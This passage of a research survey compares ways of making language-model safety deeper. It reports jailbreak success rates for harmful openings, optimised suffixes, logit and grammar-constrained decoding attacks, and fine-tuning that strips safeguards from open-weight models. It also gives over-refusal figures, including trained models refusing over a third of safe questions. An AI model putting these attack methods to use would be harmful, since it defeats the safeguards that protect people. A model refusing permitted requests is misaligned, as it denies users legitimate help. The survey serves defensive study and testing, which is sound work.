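The researchers used 256 harmful requests to train Llama-2-7B-chat further. The table shows attack success before and after.

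| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker writes 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Attacker writes 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

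The training also made the model's predictions diverge more from the base model's at later positions, as intended. It lowered the model's win rate on AlpacaEval only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The low success rates for harmful openings are partly expected, because the model was trained to recover from openings of up to 100 tokens and the test used at most 40. But the model also became more resistant to attacks that the training data did not include. Attacks that varied the sampling settings succeeded only 1.0% of the time on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful requests. Optimised suffixes also became less effective, though they still worked almost one time in five. Qi and colleagues warn that attacks designed for the new defence might succeed more often.

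### What DPO changes inside the network

A model might also keep the internal mechanisms for producing harmful text and learn not to use them. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for these mechanisms in GPT2-medium.

They first trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's hidden states with 94% accuracy. They then searched the feed-forward layers, which SafeLLM also edits, for stored vectors (lists of numbers) that pointed in a similar direction to the classifier's weights. Several of these vectors raised the model's scores for insults and swear words.

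The researchers next trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen because they tend to draw out extremely toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights barely changed. Every set had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the toxic components remained.

DPO left the toxic components $v_i$ in the feed-forward sum $\sum_i m_i v_i$ almost unchanged but reduced their multipliers $m_i$, which depend on the text so far. Lee and colleagues attribute this to tiny changes across many layers that together shift the hidden states away from the region that activates the toxic components. The researchers could reactivate those components and make the model toxic again.

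The change was incomplete. For example, the original model's most likely next word after "Holy" was a swear word. DPO made "cow" the most likely, but the swear word remained among the top five.

Another comparison in the same study supports the sceptics. The researchers left the model untrained and subtracted the classifier's direction from the hidden states near the end of the network as it generated text. This nearly fixed adjustment works much like a learned logit bias, because those hidden states lead almost directly to the logits. It lowered toxicity to 0.245, about 85% of the reduction that DPO achieved, with a similar loss of fluency. Toxicity depends heavily on vocabulary, so the gap between the two methods could be wider for dangerous advice written in ordinary words.

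*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) disputes part of the explanation. In its experiments, copying the toxic components' activation levels from DPO-trained models into the original models reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. It should have reproduced most of the reduction if those components were mainly responsible. DPO therefore does much more than turn down a few toxic components, but this result doesn't suggest that it removes them.

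### Tracking the balance between refusing and complying

The experiments so far compare a model before and after training. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, follow a single model through an answer. Their method, Temporal Logit Observability, uses two word lists. One has 26 words and phrases associated with refusal, such as "I'm sorry", and the other has 21 associated with compliance, such as "Sure". At each step $t$, the software averages the ten highest logits from each list and subtracts:

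$$S_t = \mu_{\text{comply}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refuse}}(t)$$

If the averages are 7 for compliance and 4 for refusal, the margin is 3. A negative margin means refusal words score higher on average. The software also records the crossing time, the first step at which the margin becomes negative.

Park and colleagues ran three kinds of jailbreak on four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters, using 60 harmful requests for each combination of jailbreak and model. The models usually crossed into refusal early when a jailbreak failed, and late or never when it succeeded. In one example, Mistral crossed at token 5 in a failed attack and at token 42 in a successful one, which was too late to prevent a harmful answer.

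The average margin over the first five tokens predicted reasonably well whether an attack succeeded. Given one successful and one failed attack, it ranked them correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average over the whole answer did no better, at 75.8%. This fits the view that the opening largely determines whether an attack succeeds, although it doesn't show causation. A simple keyword search for refusals reached 74.8%, so the logits added only a little information.

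Attacks with similar success rates can produce different margins. The nested-fiction attack succeeded 55.0% of the time on Llama and 58.3% on Qwen. Park and colleagues placed the average margin during successful attacks on a scale from 0, the average for all the harmful requests, to 1, the average for harmless requests in the same format. Llama's value was 0.84 and Qwen's was 0.31, so successful attacks produced margins much closer to those for harmless requests on Llama than on Qwen.

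They also used the crossing time to build a defence that stops the answer if refusal words have not taken the lead within five tokens. It reduced the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, but the effect varied widely with the attack and the model. The table averages their results across the four models.

| Attack | Without early stopping | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 57.9% | 3.3% |
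| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Manipulation over several turns | 17.1% | 17.1% |

The rule did not reduce the success of multi-turn attacks on any model. Against optimised suffixes, it cut the success rate from 76.7% to 8.3% on Qwen but only from 56.7% to 53.3% on Mistral. It raised no false alarms on plain harmless requests, but it stopped 46.0% of harmless requests written in the same formats as the attacks. An added condition reduced this to 12.6%. The rule apparently responded to the format of a request as well as its harmfulness.

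A more basic limitation for judging depth is that the method measures only a preference for words on its lists, so a model that avoided harm without using refusal language would look compliant. The fixed English lists also worked poorly on Qwen, where their predictions of whether the suffix attack would succeed were little better than guessing.

### Teaching harmless code as a second choice

Decoding restrictions can block a trained refusal by making its words unavailable. A model trained only to refuse then has no obvious safe alternative.

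CodeShield supplies one for programming requests. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, train the model to follow a ranking:

$$\text{refusal} \succ \text{harmless code} \succ \text{harmful code}$$

Suppose the child from the earlier example asks for a program that prints the name of the present. The best response is to decline in a sentence. If the model can write only code, it should write an unrelated program, such as one that sorts numbers, instead of one that prints "puppy".

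CodeShield keeps the DPO loss and changes the pairs. The model learns from one set of pairs to prefer a refusal to harmless code, and from the other to prefer harmless code to harmful code. Zhang and colleagues matched each of 2,000 harmful requests with five unrelated programs drawn at random from a large collection, which gives 20,000 pairs. The variety matters because an attacker could easily rule out a single standard reply. They also trained the models on 40,000 ordinary programming tasks to keep them useful.

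For comparison, they trained other copies with DPO using only refusals as the preferred responses. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that succeeded on two benchmarks with 502 requests in total.

| Model | What it may write | Original | DPO with refusals only | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Anything | 28.4% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Only code | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
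| Qwen2.5-7B | Anything | 71.9% | 34.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Only code | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Anything | 54.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Only code | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

On Qwen2.5-Coder, training with refusals barely reduced harmful code once the model could not refuse, as the sceptics would predict. On the other two models, it still reduced harmful code substantially. DPO used harmful programs as the rejected responses, and some of its effect on them evidently lasted when the refusal words were unavailable, so these two models had learned more than a preference for refusal words.

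CodeShield did much better in every restricted test. Oddly, though, Qwen2.5-7B was safer when it could write only code than when it could write anything. If it had learned to avoid harmful programs in general, it should have been safe in both cases. It seems to have learned to produce the harmless substitute more thoroughly than it learned to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who could revise the restriction up to ten times after seeing the model's responses. The success rate stayed between 4.4% and 12.6%, depending on the model and benchmark. This test provides better evidence than a fixed attack would, but it covers only one way of adapting. The success rates depend on an automated judge, which agreed with human reviewers on 87% of a sample of 100 responses.

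The effect on ordinary programming varied by model. Llama-3-8B's average first-attempt score on two coding tests fell from 53.7% to 46.9%, while one of the other two models gained about two points and the other lost about two.

### Teaching a harmless answer after an agreeable opening

Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to prose in *Strategic Deflection*. They train a model to sound cooperative but answer a harmless question on the same subject instead. If a child asked how to open a present without anyone noticing, the model might begin "Sure, here's how" and then explain how to wrap a present neatly.

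The researchers combined 100 harmful requests with 34 agreeable openings to make 3,400 training and validation examples. In each example, the preferred and rejected responses start with the same opening and differ only in the text after it.

They used Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), a relative of DPO that does not need a reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr)\bigr] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\bigr]$$

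The symbols are the same as in the DPO loss. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, directly rewards the model for giving the preferred response a high probability.

The shared opening has a useful mathematical consequence. Let $o$ be the opening, $s$ the safe continuation and $u$ the unsafe one. The comparison in the loss then simplifies:

$$\log \pi_\theta(o, s \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(o, u \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x, o) - \log \pi_\theta(u \mid x, o)$$

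Because the probability of the opening cancels out, training can reduce this part of the loss only by changing what the model writes after the opening. Making the opening less likely, which is the shortcut behind shallow alignment, does not reduce it.

The table shows attack success on the 520 requests in AdvBench, first for direct requests and then for an attack that interferes with the logits during generation.

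| Model | Direct, before | Direct, after | Logit attack, before | Logit attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.0% | 1.5% | 92.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.2% | 0.4% | 94.7% | 13.1% |

When nobody interfered with decoding, the models still refused most direct harmful requests. The rate of explicit refusals fell slightly on Llama-2 and Mistral, and from 95.8% to 85.6% on Llama-3.2. Scores on four short tests of general ability changed little.

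Rachidy and colleagues also reproduced Qi and colleagues' recovery training on Llama-2. The logit attack succeeded 59.4% of the time against recovery training and 34.9% of the time against Strategic Deflection. Recovery training had worked very well against harmful openings, but it taught the model to recover by refusing, and the logit attack can suppress late refusals as well as early ones. Training a model to refuse at more positions therefore deepens the defence, but the defence still depends on particular words.

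The choice of loss also mattered. When the researchers trained Llama-3.2 on the same pairs with DPO, the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% for CPO. CPO's extra term may explain the difference, because DPO can widen the gap in probability between two responses while making both less likely.

The test was fairly close to the training data, since it also used an agreeable opening followed by numbered steps. The test does not show how the model would respond to an attacker who expected deflection and asked follow-up questions.

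### Evidence from newer methods

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the diagnosis that ordinary safety training is shallow, and suggests that other methods can go deeper. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still describes deep alignment as an open challenge. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe responses in three models. Between token positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 on the paper's scale with a staged version of DPO and 3.3 with standard DPO. Standard DPO's effect was weaker at these positions but did not disappear. The staged version also resisted harmful openings better.

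Safety training can change more of what a reasoning model writes, because the model produces hidden reasoning before its answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains such models to use their reasoning to judge safety. The trained model's predictions differed from the base model's throughout its responses to safety prompts, including the final answer, but stayed close to them on general prompts.

In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a conversation before it decides how to respond. Safety training changed its predictions throughout this assessment. The difference was largest near the decision and then faded. The paper also found that versions with and without safety training both differed from the base model at every position, because both used the new response format. A large divergence from a base model can therefore reflect a change of format, so it needs support from behavioural tests.

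Some safety training is deliberately narrow. *SafeSteer* (2026) restricts its main training loss to a small set of safety-related tokens to protect the model's general ability. This comes close to training a token preference into the weights, although the model can still apply that preference according to context.

A model may also continue a harmful answer while its hidden states carry a strong signal that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into partly written answers and examined the hidden states there. The further a harmful answer had progressed, the more clearly these states distinguished it from a harmless one. This signal may come partly from ordinary pretraining, so it doesn't prove that safety training goes deep, but training can build on it.

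These results suggest that shallow alignment comes from particular training data and objectives. Circuit breakers, which train hidden states, also held up well when attackers wrote the opening of the response. Post-training can clearly affect more than a model's first choice of words, since most of the aligned models that Kamijo and colleagues tested kept far more of their mathematical ability than base models did when that choice was masked. But each safety method has withstood only a limited set of attacks, and the recovery training's failure against logit interference shows that a method can resist one attack and fail against another.

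No one appears to have repeated Qi and colleagues' comparison on a flagship commercial model from 2026. Outsiders would need the logits of both the finished model and its base version, and the leading companies generally publish neither. Outsiders can still test whether a finished model resists attacks, but that resistance might come from deeper training or from a separate classifier that screens the model's output.

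## What each defence costs, and who can remove it

To compare the drawbacks of different defences, researchers have to test them on the same task. Paech and colleagues did this with clichés, which they call slop. Their study directly compares suppressing text during decoding with suppressing it through the weights, though it isn't about harm.

They began by measuring which words and phrases a model overuses. Gemma-3-12B wrote 2,000 stories from prompts posted on Reddit, and software compared the frequency of each word and phrase with its frequency in human writing. The name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as common in the model's stories. The researchers then tried to suppress lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns with four methods:

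- A token ban put a logit bias of −100 on the first token of each pattern.
- The backtracking sampler waited for a whole pattern to appear, then stepped back.
- Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), a new training method, built the suppression into the weights.
- DPO trained the model on the same examples as FTPO.

### Backtracking with an adjustable strength

The sampler multiplies the probability of a listed pattern's first token by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is the penalty strength. It then picks again using min-p sampling, which excludes every token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the top token's.

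Suppose "tapestry" is on the list and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 99% and the next most likely word, "Mural", 0.05%. The min-p fraction is one tenth. Paech and colleagues work out this example at a strength of 0.2, and the other rows follow from the same formula if no other word is a serious candidate.

| Strength $s$ | "Tapestry" after the penalty | "Mural" | Result |
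|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99% | 0.05% | Min-p excludes "Mural", so "Tapestry" stays |
| 0.4 | 0.0099% | 0.05% | Both remain, and "Mural" wins about five times in six |
| 1 | about 0.00000001% | 0.05% | Min-p excludes "Tapestry" |

At low strengths, the sampler therefore blocks a word only where the model has a reasonable alternative. One test used prompts that told the model to use a listed phrase exactly three times. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed 90% of the listed patterns from ordinary stories but blocked none of them when the prompt required them.

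The sampler can also block sentence patterns. It removed every instance of "It's not X, it's Y" from the output of one small model.

The main drawback is slower generation. Every time the sampler steps back, it discards text, and with a long list this can happen hundreds of times in one answer. The same hardware produced 69% less text with 1,000 patterns and 96% less with 8,000. With 8,000 patterns, a job that used to take one processor would need 25. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst-case results, because few applications need such long lists and their software generates text in chunks before checking it. A mask that tracks partial matches, like the one described earlier for "purple", would not discard any text, but the study did not include one.

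### Training a ban into the weights

FTPO avoids the delay by using the sampler to produce training data. Each time the sampler steps back, it records the text so far, the token that began the forbidden pattern and several plausible alternatives. For a story that begins "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the chosen alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

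Let $y_r$ be the logit of the rejected token $r$, and $y_c$ the logit of a chosen token $c$ from the set $C$. The gap between them is $\Delta_c = y_c - y_r$. The first part of the loss pushes this gap up until it reaches a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} w_c \log\bigl(1 + e^{\,m - \Delta_c}\bigr)}{\sum_{c \in C} w_c}, \qquad w_c = \min\Bigl(1, \max\Bigl(0, \frac{m - \Delta_c}{m}\Bigr)\Bigr)$$

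The default margin is 2. If "Elara" has a logit of 6 and "Freya" has 5, the gap is −1, the weight $w_c$ is 1 and the penalty is 3.05. If training raises the gap to 1, the weight falls to 0.5 and the penalty to 1.31. At a gap of 2, "Freya" is about 7.4 times as likely as "Elara" and the weight is zero, so training stops pushing that pair apart.

Two further terms keep the other logits close to those of the original model:

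$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FTPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$ applies to the chosen and rejected tokens. It does not penalize small changes to their logits, but it penalizes the square of any change beyond a set range. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}}$ penalizes every change to the logits of the rest of the vocabulary. DPO has no such terms to control where the lost probability goes.

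The table shows what happened to Gemma-3-12B when the researchers changed these safeguards. GPT-5 graded the writing from 0 to 100.

| Training | Writing quality | Patterns suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 0% |
| FTPO, default settings | 67.9 | 84.5% |
| Without the cut-off at the margin | 19.6 | 98.2% |
| Without the penalty on chosen and rejected tokens | 39.7 | 94.5% |
| With a much stronger penalty on those tokens | 69.7 | 55.9% |

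Without the cut-off, the model suppressed almost every listed pattern but its writing collapsed into repeated single words.

### How the four methods compared

With 8,000 patterns, the token ban reduced writing quality to 28 out of 100. The stories became repetitive and incoherent, with spelling and grammar errors. The backtracking sampler suppressed all the patterns, and its writing scored slightly higher than the original model's.

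The next table compares the two training methods. The long-story score comes from a separate test with stories of about 30,000 tokens, and GSM8K is the set of school maths problems.

| Method | Patterns on the list | Writing quality | Long stories | GSM8K | Patterns suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 88.8% | 0% |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 68.9 | 47.5 | 87.6% | 92% |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 67.3 | 49.4 | 88.0% | 90% |
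| FTPO | 8,000 | 67.5 | 52.3 | 88.9% | 83% |
| DPO | 2,000 | 63.0 | 36.6 | 84.7% | 82% |
| DPO | 4,000 | 58.2 | 34.8 | 86.1% | 81% |
| DPO | 8,000 | 54.6 | 26.9 | 86.4% | 81% |

Paech and colleagues report that FTPO keeps writing quality within 1% of the original model's, while DPO lowers it by 6 to 15 points. The scores in the table give a loss of 5 to 13 points, which is still large.

Part of that loss comes from how DPO was tuned. On a list of 1,000 patterns, raising $\beta$, the setting that keeps the trained model close to the original, reduced the damage to less than 1%. But DPO then suppressed only 74.7% of the patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO on the same list. FTPO was weaker on Llama-3.3-70B, where suppression reached 66%. That model degraded so easily that the researchers trained only its final layer. A language model graded all the writing, and the researchers recommend repeating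 the test with human readers.

### What carries over to safety

An operator who banned the first tokens of thousands of harmful phrases would probably get similarly bad prose, because the damage depends on how the listed words split into tokens, not on why someone listed them.

Backtracking may cause much less delay with a list of slurs than with the patterns Paech and colleagues chose because the model uses them constantly. Most users would rarely trigger the list, so the sampler would seldom have to step back. The training pipeline could also be useful, because an operator could test a ban during decoding and later train it into the weights.

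FTPO's success is harder to transfer to harmful content. Renaming a princess Freya doesn't make a story worse, so any sensible substitute counts as a success. With a harmful answer, FTPO could train the model to give the same answer in other words.

Paech and colleagues also wanted their methods to allow a listed phrase when a prompt asked for it, whereas a safety measure has to block harmful text even when a prompt asks for it. A writer may not mind if 8% to 17% of the clichés remain, but a company would mind if its chatbot revealed a password that often. The researchers leave the suppression of toxic text to future work.

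### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training, by contrast, may make the model refuse questions it should answer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) measured this on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open-weight reasoning model, and two versions of it with additional safety training. The percentages are the share of safe XSTest questions that each model refused.

| Version | Safe questions refused |
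|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 36.4% |

Both trained versions refused every harmful request stated directly, but were less reliable when they had to piece the request together from fragments. The training also made the model refuse more than a third of the safe questions. Those questions come from XSTest and are meant to sound dangerous, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. The result covers only one small model and two training methods.

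Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace refusals of harmless requests to the training data. Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, and the model learns which features of a request predict a refusal, including some that are harmless. If many of the harmful examples begin "Give me step-by-step instructions", the model may learn to refuse step-by-step instructions for folding a paper boat. The researchers call such features refusal triggers and propose a training method that takes them into account.

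A refusal trigger works much like an entry on a ban list, except that nobody chose it or can look it up. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also describes research that attributes many of these errors to models generalising too far from particular words or meanings. Trained refusals can therefore ignore context, which is the usual complaint about word lists.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) divides existing remedies for over-refusal into two groups. Some change the training, for example by adding a preliminary stage that teaches the model to separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones. Others leave the weights unchanged and adjust the hidden states as the model runs. According to the paper, these remedies are effective but do little to explain why a model trained on correct labels still rejects harmless questions.

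Unnecessary refusals can also do harm. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studied people who protect computer systems, whose legitimate questions often resemble an attacker's. Telling the model that the work was authorised did not have the expected effect of reducing refusals. The paper recommends that safety tests also count refusals of legitimate requests, and that developers train models to judge a user's intent from a longer stretch of conversation instead of keywords.

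With a ban, the user usually loses one word, although the ban can break a computer program. A classifier uses some of the operator's computing time. When a model refuses unnecessarily, the user loses the whole answer.

### Removing a defence from an open-weight model

When a company runs a model on its own servers, customers cannot change the decoding software or the weights, so they cannot remove either kind of defence. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run them with different software. A token ban is a setting in the decoding software, so they can leave it out, along with any output filters, detectors or guided decoding.

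Trained refusals are part of the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets them. But anyone who has the weights can also train the model further. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues described earlier, training on 100 harmful examples undid most of Llama-2-7B-chat's safety training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training can consistently undo even safeguards designed to resist it, within several hundred steps or fewer, where each step is one small update to the weights.

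O'Brien and colleagues trained models protected by circuit breakers on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the protection quickly stopped working. A business that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore weaken the model's safeguards by accident.

It may be possible to remove safety training because it mostly covers up what the model learned in earlier training, as Lee and colleagues' experiment on GPT2-medium suggested. The developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, because there is no way to recall them.

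### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

If a model never learned something, further training would have to teach it from the beginning. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on certain biology topics. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

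The filter had two stages:

1. A language model read 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics and produced a list of key terms. Software searched the training data for these terms and kept every document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the main collection.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which ones to remove.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training required. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and deleted everything the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the main collection.

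A crude word list worked here because it only had to identify the subject of a whole document. When it flagged a document by mistake, the model missed a page of training text, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The same mistake in an output filter would have blocked an answer to a user.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test, in which they could not compare the possible answers. When trained on the kind of text that the filter had removed, they substantially resisted relearning the knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards withstood. Training on Wikipedia text did not restore any of the knowledge.

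Filtering has several limits, most of which the researchers point out themselves:

- **Information in the prompt.** When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences survived further training and a helpful passage together.
- **Behaviour.** Filtering suits precise facts that appear in few documents. Studies that filtered out toxic text had much less success, and some of their models became easier to attack. A model needs no specialised knowledge to insult someone.
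- **Determined attackers.** O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. They expect the main obstacle to be good training text, since the dataset and tests that they used had cost over $200,000 to make.
- **Scale.** The models were small, had no chat training and faced only multiple-choice questions.

Teaching the models false information about the subject did not improve on filtering, and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

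In a later paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question how much of the resistance came from missing knowledge. They start from the fact that different weights can produce identical outputs, just as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 give the same product. Two such versions of a model behave identically when released but can respond to training at different speeds.

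Researchers trained the published *Deep Ignorance* models for only 293 updates. The filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the questions used for training, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. After the researchers rewrote the filtered model's weights in an equivalent form, it reached 69.3%. When they rewrote the unfiltered model's weights instead, it learned more slowly than the filtered one, even though they had not removed any data.

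Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once this effect is taken into account, but their own results are less clear-cut. On questions outside the training, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%, so the gap narrowed but did not close. The remaining gap is uncertain because there were only three runs per setting, and the test was far shorter than the original one. Still, they prove that the absence of information does not guarantee resistance, by constructing a model that contains none of it and recovers in a single step.

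Developers might make a defence harder to remove by actively suppressing knowledge during the original training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and regularly added steps that made medical text less probable. To match an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much further training on medical text as a model with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the models somewhat worse at predicting the text they were supposed to learn, although this trade-off improved with size. Rosati and colleagues' objection could apply here too, since the comparison depends on how quickly each model learns.

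### Names that ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, it stopped partway through its answer, deleted the text and displayed an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the chat also ended if the user's prompt contained the name. This was a string filter, and it stopped the whole conversation instead of making the model use another word.

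The AI Incident Database lists five other names that have the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. It attributes the errors to hard-coded filters, probably meant to prevent harmful or defamatory claims about these people.

Hood's case shows why a company might want such a filter. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had falsely named Hood, an Australian mayor, among those found guilty in a bribery case. According to his lawyers, he had reported the bribes. Blocking his name prevents every version of the false claim, but also every true statement about him.

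OpenAI did not explain the individual cases. It said ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy, and later that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. The threat of legal action doesn't fully explain the list either. Reporters whose tests appear in the AI Incident Database found that ChatGPT could still write the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023.

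OpenAI soon fixed the problem with "David Mayer", but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still caused an error. None of these reports measured whether the filter reduced false claims, but they do document its side effects. Several people share the name David Mayer, and a teacher who pasted in a class list with that name on it would have lost the conversation.

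### Keyword libraries in China

China has made keyword lists part of a national standard. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets safety requirements for public services that generate text, images, audio or video. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, is aimed mainly at services that could influence public opinion, and supports their registration with the authorities. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an earlier document from the same standards committee, already required providers to submit a safety assessment when they registered.

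An appendix to the 2025 standard, marked as reference material, calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords that covers 17 kinds of risk and is updated at least once a week. Eight of the risks come under "socialist core values" and include violence, pornography and inciting people to overthrow the state. The other nine are kinds of discrimination. The library's purpose is therefore political control as well as safety in the usual sense.

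The standard lists 14 further risks, such as revealing trade secrets or invading someone's privacy, but sets no keyword quota for them. These harms depend more on facts than on vocabulary. Under the appendix, classifiers should cover all 31 risks.

Providers can use keywords to filter training data, check what users type and test samples of the model's output. If the model runs on a user's own device, the software must check the output with a keyword library or similar technology, and update the library when the device is online. The standard does not require a token ban during decoding. On a personal device, the user could also avoid the keyword check by running the model with other software.

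Blocking keywords alone would not be enough to pass the assessment. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard tests the model's original output, before any later processing, so an output filter cannot make up for a model that often produces forbidden content. People must check at least 1,000 answers by hand, which reduces the danger that a provider uses the same keyword list to block text and to grade it.

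The standard also limits unnecessary refusals. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it should refuse and no more than 5% of those that it should answer. The second group must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious or other beliefs, where a simple keyword filter would probably block too much.

These are pass marks, and the standard contains no results from actual services. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and often release new models.
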